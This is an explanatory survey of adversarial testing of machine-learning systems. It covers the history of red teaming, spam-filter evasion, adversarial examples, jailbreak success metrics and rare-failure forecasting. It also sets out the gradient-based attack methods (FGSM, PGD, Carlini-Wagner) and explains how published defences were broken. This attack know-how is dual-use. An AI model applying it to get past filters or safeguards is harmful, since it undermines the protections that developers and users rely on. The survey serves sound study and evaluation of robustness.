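# Adversarial testing of machine-learning systems: methods and how claims of fooling them hold up

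## Adversarial examples, red teams and the terms used to describe them

Adversarial testing is the deliberate search for inputs that make a machine-learning system fail. A tester may print a pattern that keeps a camera system from detecting the person carrying it, or write a prompt that gets a chatbot to break its own rules. Ordinary testing, by contrast, measures how often a system errs on the inputs it will usually receive.

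Adversarial testing has two origins. Red teams came from military planning and computer security and are mainly a way of organising people. Research on attacks against learned classifiers started with spam filters and consists mostly of mathematics and code. The two developed largely separately, which is one reason why claims of fooling a system can mean such different things.

### Red teams

An army can test a plan by having some of its own officers play the enemy. *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), by the Defense Science Board, an advisory committee to the US Secretary of Defense, defines red teams broadly as groups that an enterprise sets up to challenge its own plans, programmes and assumptions. The definition includes devil's advocates and outside advisers, but the relevant sense here is the surrogate adversary. Red teaming was practised before it had that name.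 In war games between 1923 and 1935, the US Naval War College showed that aircraft carriers could act on their own, and the result influenced what the Navy bought. The Defense Science Board also warned that some red teams are too weak to challenge the side they are testing, and that some imagine an enemy who thinks just as they do. A red team may therefore find no problems because it tested very little.

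Computing got its own version in the 1960s, when time-sharing let several people use one machine at once and one user's program might read another's data. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, recount that the Rand Corporation carried out "penetration studies" for the US government, in which it tried to get round a system's security controls. By October 1972 a panel under the consultant James P. Anderson had told the Air Force that such "tiger teams" had succeeded every time they tried. The panel thought patching the holes one by one was probably futile. Karger and Schell (2002), in *Thirty Years Later*, recall that the military found significant vulnerabilities even in Multics, a time-sharing system more secure than its contemporaries.

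In AI, red teaming is organised testing in which people or programs attack a system on behalf of those responsible for it. An executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in 2025, used a similar definition. Carnegie Mellon University (2024) summarises it as structured testing that uses adversarial methods to find flaws and vulnerabilities, often together with the developers. Researchers disagree about how much the testing should cover. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, objected that public events had narrowed the term to typing hostile prompts into a chatbot. *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, a 2025 paper, recommends that AI teams imitate adversaries realistically, as security teams do. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) extends the scope further, to the organisation, its incentives and the setting in which people will use the product.

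### From spam filters to image classifiers

A classifier is a program that has learned from labelled examples to sort inputs into classes. A simple example is a spam filter, which computes a score for each message and sends any that score above a threshold to the junk folder. To fool the filter, a spammer has to write a message that scores below the threshold but still sells the product.

Spammers were already getting past filters by hand, inserting innocent words and breaking up suspicious ones with stray punctuation, when Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) modelled the contest as a formal game in *Adversarial Classification*. In the game, each change has a cost and getting through has a payoff. The spammer looks for the set of changes with the lowest total cost that gets the message past the filter, and gives up if that cost exceeds the payoff. In the model, each side knows everything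 about the other. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called this assumption unrealistic and studied attackers who lack perfect knowledge of the filter.

Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, date the field from these spam papers and complain that later authors date it from 2014. They also describe how, in 2005, spammers began to put their text inside an attached image, where a text filter could not read it. Defenders responded with software that extracts text from images, and spammers then covered the images with random noise. An adaptive attack is one redesigned in this way to counter a particular defence.

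Until 2013, work on evasion covered mainly linear classifiers, which add up weighted evidence. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) removed much of the hope that more complicated models would resist. They gave a general method for attacking neural networks and other non-linear classifiers, and showed that it could easily evade detectors of malicious PDF files. The method follows the direction in which small changes to the input lower the classifier's score fastest. They also noted that an attacker should not stop just past the threshold, because the defender could undo the attack by adjusting the threshold slightly.

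In the same year, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) did something similar to photographs in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and coined the term "adversarial examples". For every image they tried, on every network they studied, they found a nearly identical image that the network got wrong. They made AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, label a series of unrelated pictures "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The term has since widened to cover any input that someone has deliberately built or altered so that a model gets it wrong, whether or not a person can see the alteration.

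### Why tiny changes can add up

A linear classifier might take 1,000 inputs, such as the brightness values of a small picture. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and labels the picture "cat" if the total is above zero. In this example, every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1. Raising each input that has a positive weight by 0.01, and lowering each input that has a negative weight by the same amount, increases every product by 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Across all 1,000 inputs, these small increases raise the score by 1, so a picture that scored −0.6 now scores 0.4 and is classified as a cat.

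Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, give the general rule that with n inputs, weights of average size m and a shift of ε in each input, the score can move by ε × m × n. It moves this far only if every shift pushes the score in the same direction. If a coin toss decides the direction of each of a thousand small shifts that could together move the score by 1, they mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.03. Random noise is therefore a poor substitute for an attacker. When Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to handwritten digits, the digits became hardly readable but the classifier still got about half of them right, whereas adversarial distortions of around 0.06 brought accuracy to zero.

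The arithmetic is exact for linear models, but the predicted growth with n depends on the weights staying the same size as inputs are added, which is not guaranteed. For deep networks, the linear explanation is a hypothesis. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that these networks behave almost linearly because designers choose components that make them easy to train. This is plausible, but *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) lists excessive linearity as only one of several proposed explanations. Theorists were still working on the question in 2026, when *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* appeared.

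### Detectors and language models

An image classifier scores each class it knows for the whole picture and gives the highest-scoring class as its answer. An object detector also locates objects. It draws boxes, each with a name and a confidence score, and the software normally discards boxes whose confidence falls below a set threshold. A detector can be fooled in more ways than a classifier, since it may miss an object, give it the wrong name, or report one where there is none. Much of the research on detectors uses an adversarial patch, a printed or displayed pattern computed to mislead a vision model when it appears in the image.

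A language model takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The resulting text has no single correct label, so it usually counts as wrong when the model has complied with a request that its developer meant it to refuse. An input that causes this is called a jailbreak. A person, a program or another model has to judge whether the answer complied, and judges sometimes disagree.

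### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

These failures are hard to interpret without a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Most of the field uses some form of the one Biggio and Roli set out. The US standards institute NIST classifies attacks similarly in its 2025 taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues.

Some attack goals are much harder to achieve than others. Making a camera misread a stop sign in any way is easier than making it read the sign as a speed limit of 80, because many wrong answers count as success instead of one.

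In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights. Biggio and Roli treat this as the way to measure the worst case, although the measurement is only as good as the tester's attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the internals and often works by sending queries and reading the answers. Biggio and Roli point out that even this attacker knows something about the model. Anyone attacking a classifier of animal photographs, for example, knows that it takes pixels as input and that its makers trained it on pictures of animals.

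A black-box attacker can also train a substitute model, build the attack on that, and hope it works on the real target. An attack transfers if it works on a model other than the one it was built on. Attacks do transfer, but how well they do so varies widely. Szegedy and colleagues built adversarial digits on each of six small models and tested them on the other five, whose error rates ranged from 2% to 87%. The highest rate was between two linear classifiers that differed only in a training setting. Digits built on one neural network did not transfer to a third linear classifier, which got 21.1% of them wrong, compared with 21.2% of the unaltered digits.

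Digital and physical attacks differ in what the attacker can change. In a digital attack, the attacker edits the data the model receives, including individual pixels. In a physical attack, the attacker alters an object or a scene, and the camera, distance and lighting affect how the alteration appears in the model's input. A shift of 0.01 per pixel may be lost in the process. Digital attackers face limits too. Biggio and colleagues allowed their attacker to add content to a malicious PDF but not to remove any, because the file still had to work.

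### How testers count success

A detector's recall is the share of the objects present that it finds. If 100 people walk past and it boxes 80 of them, its recall is 80%. A detector could reach perfect recall by drawing boxes everywhere, so testers also look at precision, the share of its boxes that are correct. Lowering the confidence threshold generally raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision (AP) summarizes this trade-off in one score, roughly the precision averaged over all levels of recall, and mAP is the mean of AP over the object classes.

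A fall in AP is easy to misread because a patch can lower AP without hiding anyone. A patch that makes a detector report people who aren't there lowers AP. A patch that cuts the confidence for a real person from 0.9 to 0.6 may also lower it, even though a camera with a threshold of 0.5 still detects that person every time.

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts, or of attack goals, that the judge counts as successes. The two versions can give very different figures. Suppose a tester tries ten prompts for each of 100 forbidden requests, and for 60 of those requests exactly one of the ten prompts works. The ASR is 60% if the tester counts goals and 6% if the tester counts attempts.

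### Fooled once, fooled reliably, defeated

"Researchers fooled the system" can mean that an attack worked once, that it works reliably, or that it defeats the product built on the model. People often confuse these claims, which need different evidence. One example is enough to show that a failure exists. To show that an attack is reliable, the tester has to measure its success rate over many inputs and conditions and compare it with the error rate without any attack. To show that it defeats the product, the tester has to change what the whole product does, with any other sensors, filters or human checks in place.

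An early case shows that an attack can fool a filter without being practical. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, looked back on two attacks on the spam filter POPFile. The first added random words to a short spam message and fooled the filter, but it was useless because only 0.04% of the altered messages were delivered. The second hid a remote image in each message to report when the message had got through. After 10,000 messages to a single user, it had identified a small set of words that could get spam past the filter. However, the attack can't learn these words if the mail program doesn't load remote images. Graham-Cumming then tried flooding a filter with junk to dilute what it had learned, and needed 341,700 extra messages to get 101 of 3,417 spams delivered.

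A product can also fail while its model still works. When spammers moved their text into images, the text classifier's accuracy did not change, but the spam still got through.

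## The argument for testing systems with an adversary

The argument for adding an adversary to ordinary testing goes like this:

1. An ordinary test set measures how often a system errs on average, over inputs drawn at random.
2. Attackers do not draw inputs at random, and rare conditions may not turn up in a random sample.
3. So a system can pass its tests and still have failures that matter, and these will go unnoticed unless someone searches for them.

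The premises are mostly right, but the conclusion is a little too strong. There are other ways to learn about rare failures, although they work badly against attackers.

### Average-case and worst-case error

Suppose a model labels 95 of 100 test photographs correctly, but an attacker who can change each pixel slightly can make it mislabel 60 of those 95. The model's accuracy is 95% on the original photographs and 35% under attack.

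The average-case error is the mean of L(f(x), y), where x is an input, y the right answer, f(x) the model's answer and L the penalty for a mistake. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give a common worst-case version:

E [ max L(f(x′), y) ], over all x′ with D(x, x′) < ε

Here D measures how far the altered input x′ is from x, ε limits the size of the change, and E is the average over test inputs. "Worst case" is a slightly misleading name. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) points out that the formula takes the worst change to each input but still averages over the inputs. An attacker who can also choose the input needs only one on which the system fails.

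For many products, average performance is the right measure, and random testing estimates it well. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) uses a standard bound under which about 15,000 random tests give 95% confidence that the true error rate is at most one percentage point above the measured one. Random testing needs many more tests when some errors do far more harm than others, because the number of tests in the bound grows with the square of the largest possible loss. If the worst failure is 100 times as harmful, the bound requires 10,000 times as many tests.

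If one input in 10,000 makes a filter fail, an attacker who finds that input can send it repeatedly, and the filter will fail every time. Rare conditions fit the second premise less well, because they arise by chance and a large enough random sample would include them. A test set misses low sun on a wet road, for example, because the set is too small or because nobody collected data in winter.

Carlini and colleagues give three reasons for testing a system's worst case. One is security, because malware authors and advertisers gain when a detector or an ad-blocker fails, so they will look for failures. The paper concedes that the popular example of attacks on self-driving cars is weaker, since few people would profit from a crash.

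Another reason to test with an adversary is that if a powerful one cannot make a system fail, the system probably won't fail by chance either. This holds only if the adversary can search the conditions that might arise by chance. A system's resistance to slight pixel changes, for example, is little evidence that it will work in fog.

The last reason is scientific. Models match people on many ordinary tests, yet an adversary can often cut a model's accuracy to the level of guessing. Carlini and colleagues take this as a sign that models and people make decisions differently, so they treat robustness to an adversary as a measure of progress that ordinary accuracy does not capture.

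### How rare failures escape random tests

If a failure occurs once in 10,000 inputs, the chance that 1,000 random tests all miss it is (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000, or about 90%. In 100 million uses, the same failure will occur about 10,000 times.

If a system passes n random tests without a failure, its failure rate is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. The chance of passing n tests in a row is (1 − p)^n, where p is the failure rate, and setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the bound. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the rate could still be 0.3%, which would mean 300,000 failures in 100 million uses. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 requires 30,000 tests without a failure.

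Random testing takes too many trials to confirm very low failure rates. Uesato and colleagues imagine a carmaker for which one at-fault crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. By the 3/n rule, the company would have to drive 300 million miles without such a crash before it could be 95% confident that the car was worth selling. (An appendix to the paper overstates the difficulty by putting the chance of seeing no failure in 2/p tests, where p is the failure rate, above 50%. The correct figure is about 14%.) Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion runs. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure.

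All these figures assume that the tests are independent draws from the conditions of real use. If those conditions change, the bound no longer applies.

### An experiment comparing random and guided search

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind measured how much a search can help. They tested agents, programs that had learned by trial and error to perform a task in simulation. One kind drove a car and failed if it hit a wall. The other kept a humanoid body standing and failed if the body fell. The tester could choose the shape of the track or the body's starting pose, but only from those the simulation could also produce at random.

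A good agent fails so rarely that a search has almost no failures to learn from. The typical humanoid agent had trained for about 300,000 episodes and fell about once in 110,000. The researchers therefore used the training records, in which earlier, clumsier versions of the agent failed often, to train a small network to predict how likely a given starting condition was to end in failure. The guided search drew 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses, ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

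| | Driving, random | Driving, guided | Humanoid, random | Humanoid, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median episodes to first failure | 1,000 | 5 | 110,000 | 33 |
| Time to first failure, including training the predictor | 2.7 hours | 6 minutes | 77 hours | 76 minutes |
| Episodes to estimate the failure rate within a factor of three | 11,000 | 750 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The first row compares five agents on each task. The median saving was 198-fold for driving and 3,100-fold for the humanoid. The saving in time was smaller, about 27-fold and 61-fold, because the predictor itself took time to train. The researchers also replayed the starts that had caused failures in training. This often beat random testing, but it found no failures for one humanoid agent, which had learned to cope with those poses but still fell from others.

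A guided search picks hard cases, so its raw failure rate is much higher than the real one. The researchers corrected for this with importance sampling, which gives less weight to cases the search over-represents. If the search picks a certain kind of track 50 times as often as random testing would, each crash on such a track counts as one-fiftieth of a crash. The method also needed far fewer episodes than random testing, as the last row of the table shows.

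The experiment is strong evidence that random testing can waste much effort looking for rare accidents, but weaker evidence about attackers, because the adversary could not build abnormal inputs. The method also relies on the finished agent failing in much the same ways as its earlier versions. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the search could miss a failure that first appeared late in training.

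### Forecasting rare failures instead of searching for them

A language model might refuse a prompt 999 times and give a harmful answer the next time, so a tester who tries the prompt once will probably see nothing wrong. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead measure a prompt's "elicitation probability", the chance that a sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour.

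At least one bad answer can be likely across many prompts even when each prompt is very unlikely to produce one. If prompt i elicits a bad answer with probability pᵢ, the chance of at least one bad answer is 1 minus the product of all the terms (1 − pᵢ). With 100,000 prompts that each have a probability of one in 100,000, the chance is about 63%.

To forecast the worst prompt in a large deployment, Jones and colleagues convert each measured probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). They then take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line:

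log(1/n) = aψ + b

Here ψ is the score that only one prompt in n exceeds, and a and b are constants estimated from the fit. The researchers extend the line to a larger n and convert the score back into a probability. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of maxima, gives some reason to expect a straight line, but whether one appears has to be checked against data.

They tested this on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 would perform. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence,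 which takes less computation than measuring the chance of any useful answer. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers, the method was right 75% of the time in predicting when the worst prompt would succeed more often than not.

Forecasting weakens the claim that rare failures go unnoticed unless someone searches for them, but only for prompts that resemble the test prompts. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt to the model, and their simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times the size of the test.

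Several groups have since tried to estimate these small probabilities with less computation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling, as the driving experiment did, but draws answers from deliberately unsafe versions of the model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model and devote more of the sampling to half-written answers that seem likely to end badly. The estimates are not yet dependable. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, warn that existing estimators can be biased or return zero for the rarest events, and *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "still in its infancy".

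### What a failed attack proves

One successful attack is enough to prove a weakness, but a failed attack proves much less because a better one may exist. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works, which no list of failed attacks can do. Testers usually cannot compute the maximum in the worst-case formula, so they report the highest loss they found, and the true maximum may be higher. By 2018, according to Gilmer and colleagues, three papers had together shown that 18 published defences were weaker than first reported.

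An adversarial search that finds no failures is weaker evidence of a low failure rate than a random test that finds none. If a system passes a thousand random tests, we can be 95% confident that it fails on less than about 0.3% of similar inputs. Failed attacks give no such bound, because they are not a random sample of what future attackers will try. How much they show depends on how skilled the testers were and how hard they tried.

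One partial check is to give the attacker more power. A stronger attacker can do anything a weaker one can, so the success rate should not fall. Gilmer and colleagues call such a fall "hardness inversion", and it means the search for successful attacks is not working properly.

A successful attack also has limits as evidence. Jones and colleagues note that an optimiser can find failures too rare to ever come up in practice. Such a failure matters if an attacker would look for it, but otherwise it may not.

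### Certified robustness

For some systems, mathematics can rule out a whole class of attacks, including those that nobody has invented yet. The best-known method for large image classifiers is randomized smoothing, for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved a tight guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. It makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer. That answer cannot change as long as the attacker's alteration is smaller than the radius

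R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is the probability of the most common answer and p_B is that of the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) about −1.28. If σ is 0.5 and the classifier answers "cat" for 90% of the noisy copies and "dog" for the other 10%, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

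The guarantee holds because an alteration only shifts the cloud of noisy copies. After a small shift, the new cloud still largely overlaps the old one, which limits how much the vote can change. With two classes, the worst classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. For a shift of size d, the probability of "cat" then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), which stays above one half until d reaches σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A), again 0.64 in the example. The proof applies to any underlying network.

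The radius is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. Within a radius of 1, an attacker can change one pixel from black to white, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels out of 255. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Cohen and colleagues' classifier classified 49% of the test images correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5. For a radius of 3, the figure was 12%. Larger radii need more noise, which also reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 67% to 44%. Certifying one image took 100,000 noisy copies and 110 seconds, and each certificate had up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, because the method estimates p_A from a sample.

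The certificate guarantees nothing beyond its radius. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels that changes each pixel by 100 levels has a size of about 20, far beyond any radius in these results. Moving a whole picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible, but it is usually a large change by this measure. Cohen and colleagues showed that no proof can give a larger radius from p_A and p_B alone. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes attempts to certify regions of other shapes using other kinds of noise, as well as a line of negative results for smoothing. A certificate also guarantees only that the classifier's answer stays the same, even if that answer is wrong, such as "dog" for the picture of the cat.

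### Are the attackers realistic?

Gilmer and colleagues objected that much of the research defends against unrealistic attackers. They found that well over fifty papers on defences used roughly the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random image and may change it only slightly. They looked for a real product whose attackers would have to keep their changes invisible, and could not find a convincing one. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture to get past a copyright filter, because viewers will tolerate the visible change.

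Gilmer and colleagues also described a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered images until the classifier gets one wrong. Many defences against small changes raise the error rate on ordinary images, which makes this attack easier. In a demonstration, they tested a leading defence for a classifier of handwritten digits by altering only the background of each image, leaving the digits readable. The defence had no resistance to this. Drawing random lines across the image also fooled the classifier, after a median of six tries.

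Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagreed with part of this, arguing that for security the ordinary error rate matters less than whether attackers can find errors easily, repeat them and reuse them on other models. Designers should therefore estimate how often an attacker will be present. Suppose model A is right 95% of the time on ordinary inputs and 5% under attack, while model B is right 90% and 50% of the time. Model B is the better choice once attackers send more than a tenth of the inputs. In a real comparison that the paper reproduces, a defended model became worthwhile when attacks made up at least 7.1% of inputs.

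Carlini and colleagues accept that rules limiting attackers to small changes match real threats poorly, but they argue that a model that fails under these rules will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too. This is convincing when the realistic attacker can also edit the pixels, but less so when the attacker uses a printed sticker and cannot control exactly what the camera records.

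The objection is a good reason to distrust security claims that rest on tiny pixel changes, but not to stop testing with adversaries. Knocking over a stop sign is itself an adversarial test, which a self-driving car ought to pass.

### Is red teaming "security theater"?

Another complaint is that organised red teaming reassures people more than it protects them. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined six red-teaming exercises on systems including GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude, and surveyed 104 research papers. They concluded that treating red teaming as a catch-all answer to safety concerns "verges on security theater".

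All six exercises found problems, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Developers often gave few details of their fixes, so outsiders could not tell whether the fixes worked. Crowdworkers had about 30 to 50 minutes per task and tended to look for harms that were easy to produce, so harder ones may have gone untested. Feffer and colleagues also saw a conflict of interest, because a company's own team may never recommend blocking a release and an outside team usually has no power to block one.

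The release record is weaker evidence than it looks, because the fixes may have been good enough and a sample drawn from public reports would probably miss any model that a company quietly shelved. Feffer and colleagues also supply the best evidence for red teaming, which in all six cases revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

Practitioners have answered some of the criticism. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) acknowledges "a healthy dose of skepticism" about current efforts and recommends going beyond safety benchmarks on a model by imitating real attacks on whole products. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* accepts that red teaming is part of the solution, but only a small part of the tools developers should use.

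Feffer and colleagues want every public report to give the resources used, the success criteria, the fixes that followed and the other tests performed on the system. The resources matter most when a team finds nothing. Two of the six exercises involved six or seven months of work before release, and a clean result after that long is far stronger evidence than one after 40 minutes of work by a crowdworker.

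## Digital attacks and the repeated failure of defences

An attacker who knows a model's weights and can edit every pixel has ideal conditions for finding an input that fools the model. Researchers have re-tested proposed defences under these conditions for a decade. They found many to be far weaker than their designers had reported, usually because the designers had tried only attacks that were poorly suited to breaking them.

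### How gradient attacks work

A computer can calculate how steeply a model's loss (the penalty for a wrong answer) would rise or fall if any given pixel in an image were made slightly brighter. The list of these slopes for all the pixels is the gradient, written ∇L. Training uses the same kind of slopes to adjust the model's weights and lower the loss, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise it.

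The simplest version is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced along with their linear explanation of adversarial examples:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇L(x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label and ε the perturbation limit, the most that any pixel may change. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, +1 or −1, so every pixel moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. With ε at 0.007, the alteration was too small to see, but it changed the label that GoogLeNet, a leading classifier, gave to a photograph. With ε at a quarter of the brightness range, one network misclassified 89.4% of altered handwritten digits. People can still read such digits because the originals are almost purely black and white.

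One large step is the best possible move against a simple linear classifier, but in a deep network the slopes change along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α × sign(∇L(xₜ, y)))

The step size is α, and Π moves any pixel outside the permitted range back to the nearest permitted value. If ε is 8 brightness levels out of 255 and a pixel started at 100, it must stay between 92 and 108, so a step that would take it to 109 leaves it at 108.

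In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from a random point within the limit. They repeated the attack from 100,000 starting points for a handful of images, and the final losses for each image were nearly the same. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better.

The attack that Carlini and Wagner (2016) published in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* has no fixed limit. It looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label t, by minimising

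‖x′ − x‖ + c × max(max Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ)

The first term is the size of the change. Zᵢ is the model's raw score for class i, before conversion to probabilities, and the inner maximum runs over every class except t. The second term therefore shrinks as t's score rises relative to the highest other score, and stops shrinking once t's score is higher by κ. If c is too small, the image barely changes and keeps its label, and if c is too large, the attack distorts the image more than it needs to. The program searches for a value in between. The tester can then compare the size of the resulting change with any limit.

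A limit also depends on how the tester measures distance. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel, L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and L0 is the number of pixels changed. A claim of robustness holds only for the measure and limit tested. With no limit, an attack should succeed against every classifier, since the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. An attack that still fails with no limit is faulty.

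### Adversarial training

The most durable defence is to train a model on attacks against itself. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a problem with two opposed parts:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, S is the set of changes the attacker may make, and E is the average over training images. The attacker solves the inner maximum to find the change δ that raises the loss most, and the trainer solves the outer minimum to find weights that keep the loss low even under that change. In practice, the program runs PGD on a batch of images, adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images, and repeats with the new weights.

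Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on examples from their one-step attack, which cut its error rate on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues later trained networks with PGD, a multi-step attack. Their robust accuracy (the share of test images a model labels correctly under attack) was 89% on handwritten digits and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The networks had to be much larger than those needed to classify only unaltered images.

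If the loss on an image stays low even under the worst change in S, the set of permitted changes, no permitted attack can fool the model on that image, but projected gradient descent (PGD) may not find the worst change. When the attack used in training is weak, the network can also learn to make that attack fail without becoming robust.

### Defences that only blocked the search

A defence can defeat a gradient attack by making the gradient useless, without removing any adversarial examples. This is called gradient masking. An early case was defensive distillation, which trains one network and then trains a second to reproduce the first network's probabilities. Its developers reported that it cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that it also stopped the fast gradient sign method.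 That same month, Carlini and Wagner showed in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that a slightly modified standard attack could produce a chosen wrong label for 96.4% of handwritten digits. Their stronger attacks, published in August, succeeded on every image.

Distillation had made the network's raw scores very large. Suppose two classes score 200 and 0. The probability of the higher-scoring class is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1, so the gradient comes out as zero and the attack has no direction to follow. The July attack got around this essentially by scaling down the scores. Dividing both scores by 200, for example, leaves the classifier's answer unchanged but lowers the probability to 0.73, and the gradient is no longer zero.

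In 2017 Google Brain organised a competition at NIPS, a machine-learning conference, so that independent teams would attack each other's defences. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) report in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* that the final round had 107 defences and 156 attack programs. The attacks had to work without access to the defences. The organisers used 5,000 unpublished images and capped the change to each pixel at 4 to 16 brightness levels out of 255. They ranked defences by average accuracy over all the attacks.

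The winning defence was a denoiser, a network that tries to remove the attacker's changes before classification. It scored 95.3% on average but only 11.8% against the attack that worked best against it. The defence that finished 24th averaged 87.2% and never fell below 53.6%, so it would be the better choice against an attacker who could try several attacks and keep the one that worked.

The winning team, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), wrote in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* that their method made a model more robust to both white-box and black-box attacks. *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018) contradicted the white-box claim by showing that ordinary PGD, run through the denoiser and the classifier together, reduced accuracy to 0%.

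### Obfuscated gradients

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) looked for the same fault in nine defences accepted at ICLR, another leading conference. They included every accepted paper that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof, so they were not picking easy targets. Seven of the nine defences relied on what they called obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defence's own design keeps an attacker from getting a useful gradient. They broke six of these seven completely and the other partly.

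The gradients failed in different ways, and each needed a different remedy:

- Some defences put the image through a step with no usable slope, such as rounding. The attackers ran the step normally when computing the model's answer, but substituted a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. For a denoiser, whose output looks much like its input, they could simply pretend that the step did nothing.
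- Other defences changed the image or the network at random on every run, so that a gradient from one run was a poor guide to the next. The attackers averaged the gradient over many random draws, a method called expectation over transformation.
- PixelDefend and Defense-GAN ran a long chain of computations to clean up the image, which made the gradient shrink to nothing or grow without bound. For these, too, a smooth approximation was enough to attack the defence, although Defense-GAN still resisted more than half the time.

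The table compares some of the robust accuracies that the designers reported with those that Athalye and colleagues measured.

| Defence | Images | Reported | Re-measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (pixels as rows of ones and zeros) with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend (cleaning the image with a generative model) | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
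| Adversarial training with PGD | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 47% |

The resizing defence's designers had dismissed an attack over many random choices as "computationally impossible", but averaging the gradient made it practical. Thermometer encoding made models less robust than adversarial training alone, which kept 47% accuracy under attack. Its designers' own results showed signs of a problem, since adversarial examples transferred from another model cut accuracy to 67%, while their white-box attack, which should have been stronger, left it at 80%.

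### Adaptive attacks that did not adapt enough

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that almost no defence papers included an adaptive attack in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They then examined 13 recent defences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, which shows that designers could include an adaptive attack and still miss a much better one. They chose the 13 to illustrate different ideas, so the result does not show that every defence of the period was weak.

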